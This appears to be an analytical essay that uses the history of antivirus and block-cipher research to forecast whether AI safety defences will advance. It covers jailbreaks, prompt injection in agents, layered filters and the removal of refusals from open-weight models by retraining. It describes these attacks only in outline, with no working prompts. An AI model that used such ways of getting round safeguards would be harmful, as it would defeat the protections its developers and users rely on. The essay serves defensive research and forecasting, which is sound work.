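Antivirus programs traditionally looked for signatures, sequences of bytes found in known malware. By about 1990 some viruses encrypted themselves differently in each copy, so the copies had few bytes in common. Antivirus makers added other methods but still had to keep updating their products.

Antivirus developers wanted to stop every harmful program from running, but whether a program is harmful can depend on who is using it. Software that erases a disk is useful to somebody selling a computer and disastrous if an attacker runs it. In 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen argued that a perfect detector is impossible even for the narrower category of viruses. Suppose a program runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. The detector is wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is called harmless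 and doesn't spread if it is called a virus.

The signs correctly indicate a stall, but they don't measure the protection that signatures provide. A signature can prevent a great deal of damage if it reaches most computers before the virus does.

The signs also apply only to the property that defenders have chosen. Since 2008, Apple's iPhone has normally run only programs that carry a cryptographic code from an approved source. The phone can enforce this rule without analysing what a program does. Approved programs can still be harmful, and owners have less choice about what to install, but the rule blocks many attacks that a list of signatures would miss. A bad score on these signs may therefore be a reason to choose a different property rather than give up.

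### Ciphers that improved without an enforcement point

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of a fixed size. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking such ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences that appear unusually often in the results. These differences give clues to the key.

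Biham and Shamir's differential attack on DES, then the US encryption standard, eventually needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, far too many to be practical. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers of DES had known about the method since 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. DES was weaker against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

Later designers turned both methods into numerical targets. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed the cipher that became AES, the successor to DES. In any four rounds of AES, a chain of differences must pass through at least 25 steps that replace one byte with another. The chance that a step produces the difference the attacker needs is at most 2⁻⁶, so the estimated chance for the whole chain is at most:

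> (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

The attacker would need about 2¹⁵⁰ pairs to expect one success, but a 128-bit block has only 2¹²⁸ possible values. AES uses at least ten rounds. In 2011, a decade after it became a standard, the best published attack on the full version with 128-bit keys was only about four times faster than trying every key.

A forecaster who insisted on an enforcement point would have wrongly expected block cipher research to stall. Cryptographers can state a general property: without the key, nobody should be able to distinguish the cipher from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. But no component checks this property, and nobody has proved that AES has it. Studying attacks still helped designers build much stronger ciphers. They could measure an attack's success exactly, and they could add rounds that made attacks much harder with a modest loss of speed.

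Another cipher, COCONUT98, shows why researchers should not define a security property in terms of a particular attack. Serge Vaudenay designed it in 1998 with a proof that it resisted ordinary differential attacks. The next year David Wagner broke it by combining patterns from the two halves of the cipher. The proof was correct but didn't cover that method.

### How much the signs can show

Four histories are a small sample, and they are on the list because their outcomes are known. That knowledge can make early clues seem more obvious than they were. XSS is a weak independent test because it has nearly the same cause as SQL injection. Malware and ciphers are also famous cases, and fields that faded without a clear result are missing. In a fairer test, people would score obscure fields from old documents without knowing what happened next.

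The signs also overlap, so counting each one as independent evidence would give far too much confidence. A fix enforced at a point attackers can't influence will usually stop later variants and survive adaptive attacks. If builders adopt it, new systems will probably have fewer flaws. Suppose each favourable sign triples the odds of an advance. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187. If the seven contain only as much information as two independent signs, the odds rise ninefold.

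### Four verdicts on AI models

The same questions give different answers for four parts of the field. The column on agents covers unauthorised actions, not misleading text.

| Sign | Harmful content from general models | Prompt injection in agents | Narrow hazards behind layered filters | Models with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No agreed definition of harm | Yes, for actions and data flows | Partly, for a short list of subjects | No for harmful replies, yes for excluded training data |
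| Prediction | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Enforcement point | No | Yes: software outside the model | Partly: attackers can fool the filters | Only before release |
| Later variants | No general fix | Yes, within the stated rules | Some | No general fix |
| Adaptive attacks | Most defences fail | Promising, but few tests | Strong systems resist for hours or days | Retraining removes refusals |
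| Affordable fix | None available | Not yet for many tasks | Yes, as a mitigation | Data filtering may be |
| New systems | Better against typical attacks | Too early to tell | Better, but unevenly | Little sign of it |

The percentages below are judgements about the end of 2029, not calculations.

#### Harmful content from general models

Research on preventing harmful content in general has stalled. Developers have not agreed on a property to enforce, and they have no component that could enforce one. There is about an 80% chance that they will still have no fix that reliably stops new kinds of jailbreak across all harmful subjects.

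The history of ciphers is the best reason to doubt this verdict. Cryptographers made progress without an enforcement point, and jailbreak researchers may find a similar way to measure how close a model is to giving a harmful answer. They might start with monitors that read a model's internal signals. AI systems could also speed up the research, so past delays are a poor guide to how long it will take.

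Cryptographers could tell exactly when an attack had succeeded, while jailbreak researchers often disagree about whether one has. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. Researchers have made some progress on limited problems with adversarial training, but it has been slow.

#### Prompt injection in agents

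Research on stopping unauthorised actions is advancing. There is about a 75% chance that the best designs will still block new forms of attack that would otherwise break their stated rules. CaMeL and similar systems enforce those rules in ordinary software, which persuasive wording can't influence.

The main doubt is whether anyone will use these designs. With full enforcement, CaMeL still fails many tasks it would otherwise complete, and developers may conclude from good scores on tests such as AgentDojo that better-trained models don't need the protection. Rando and colleagues note that realistic tests of agents take substantial resources to extend, so a good result on a simulated assistant may be weak evidence about a commercial one.

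The chance that most widely used agents will enforce such rules by default is closer to 50%. XSS is a reason for caution, because turning an apparently simple remedy into tools developers could use reliably took more than a decade. But memory safety shows that a fix can become less burdensome, and Randori's results suggest that agents can already recover some of the lost tasks.

#### Narrow hazards behind layered filters

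Filters for a few very dangerous subjects are getting better at mitigating jailbreaks, but they are unlikely to eliminate them. There is about a 60% chance that universal jailbreaks for the best-defended subjects will become harder to find but that experts will still find them. UK AISI's experts needed far longer to break the later of two systems, but they have broken every system they have tested.

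AI attackers are the strongest reason to expect a worse result. Hours of expert work are an obstacle for a person, but a capable model might run thousands of attempts at once. Making attacks harder is also less reassuring if a single success can cause enormous harm. Automation won't necessarily favour attackers, because developers can use the same models to test their filters and can ban accounts that keep trying, but it makes the forecast less certain than the one for general harmful content.

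#### Models with downloadable weights

Research on making refusals survive retraining has stalled. There is about an 85% chance that somebody with a copy of a leading downloadable model will still be able to remove most of its refusals cheaply. The attacker can change the model as well as the request. Image-classifier researchers normally excluded attacks that change the model, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it inaccurate.

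Rando and colleagues explain that this also makes defences harder to test. An evaluator must search through possible changes to the model's parameters, and a model can have a thousand times more parameters than an input has values. Attackers have broken many proposed defences by changing both the model and the request. It is also hard to verify that a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge, because it may still contain information it no longer produces.

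Filtering the training data has a better chance because it relies on a different property, which is that the model never learns from certain material. The developer can enforce this before release, when the attacker has no control over the model. The iPhone's rule about approved programs similarly avoids judging each program's behaviour. An attacker who has the missing material can put it back, so filtering is most promising for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Filtering has perhaps a 40% chance of keeping at least one such hazard out of reach of most people who download a leading model.
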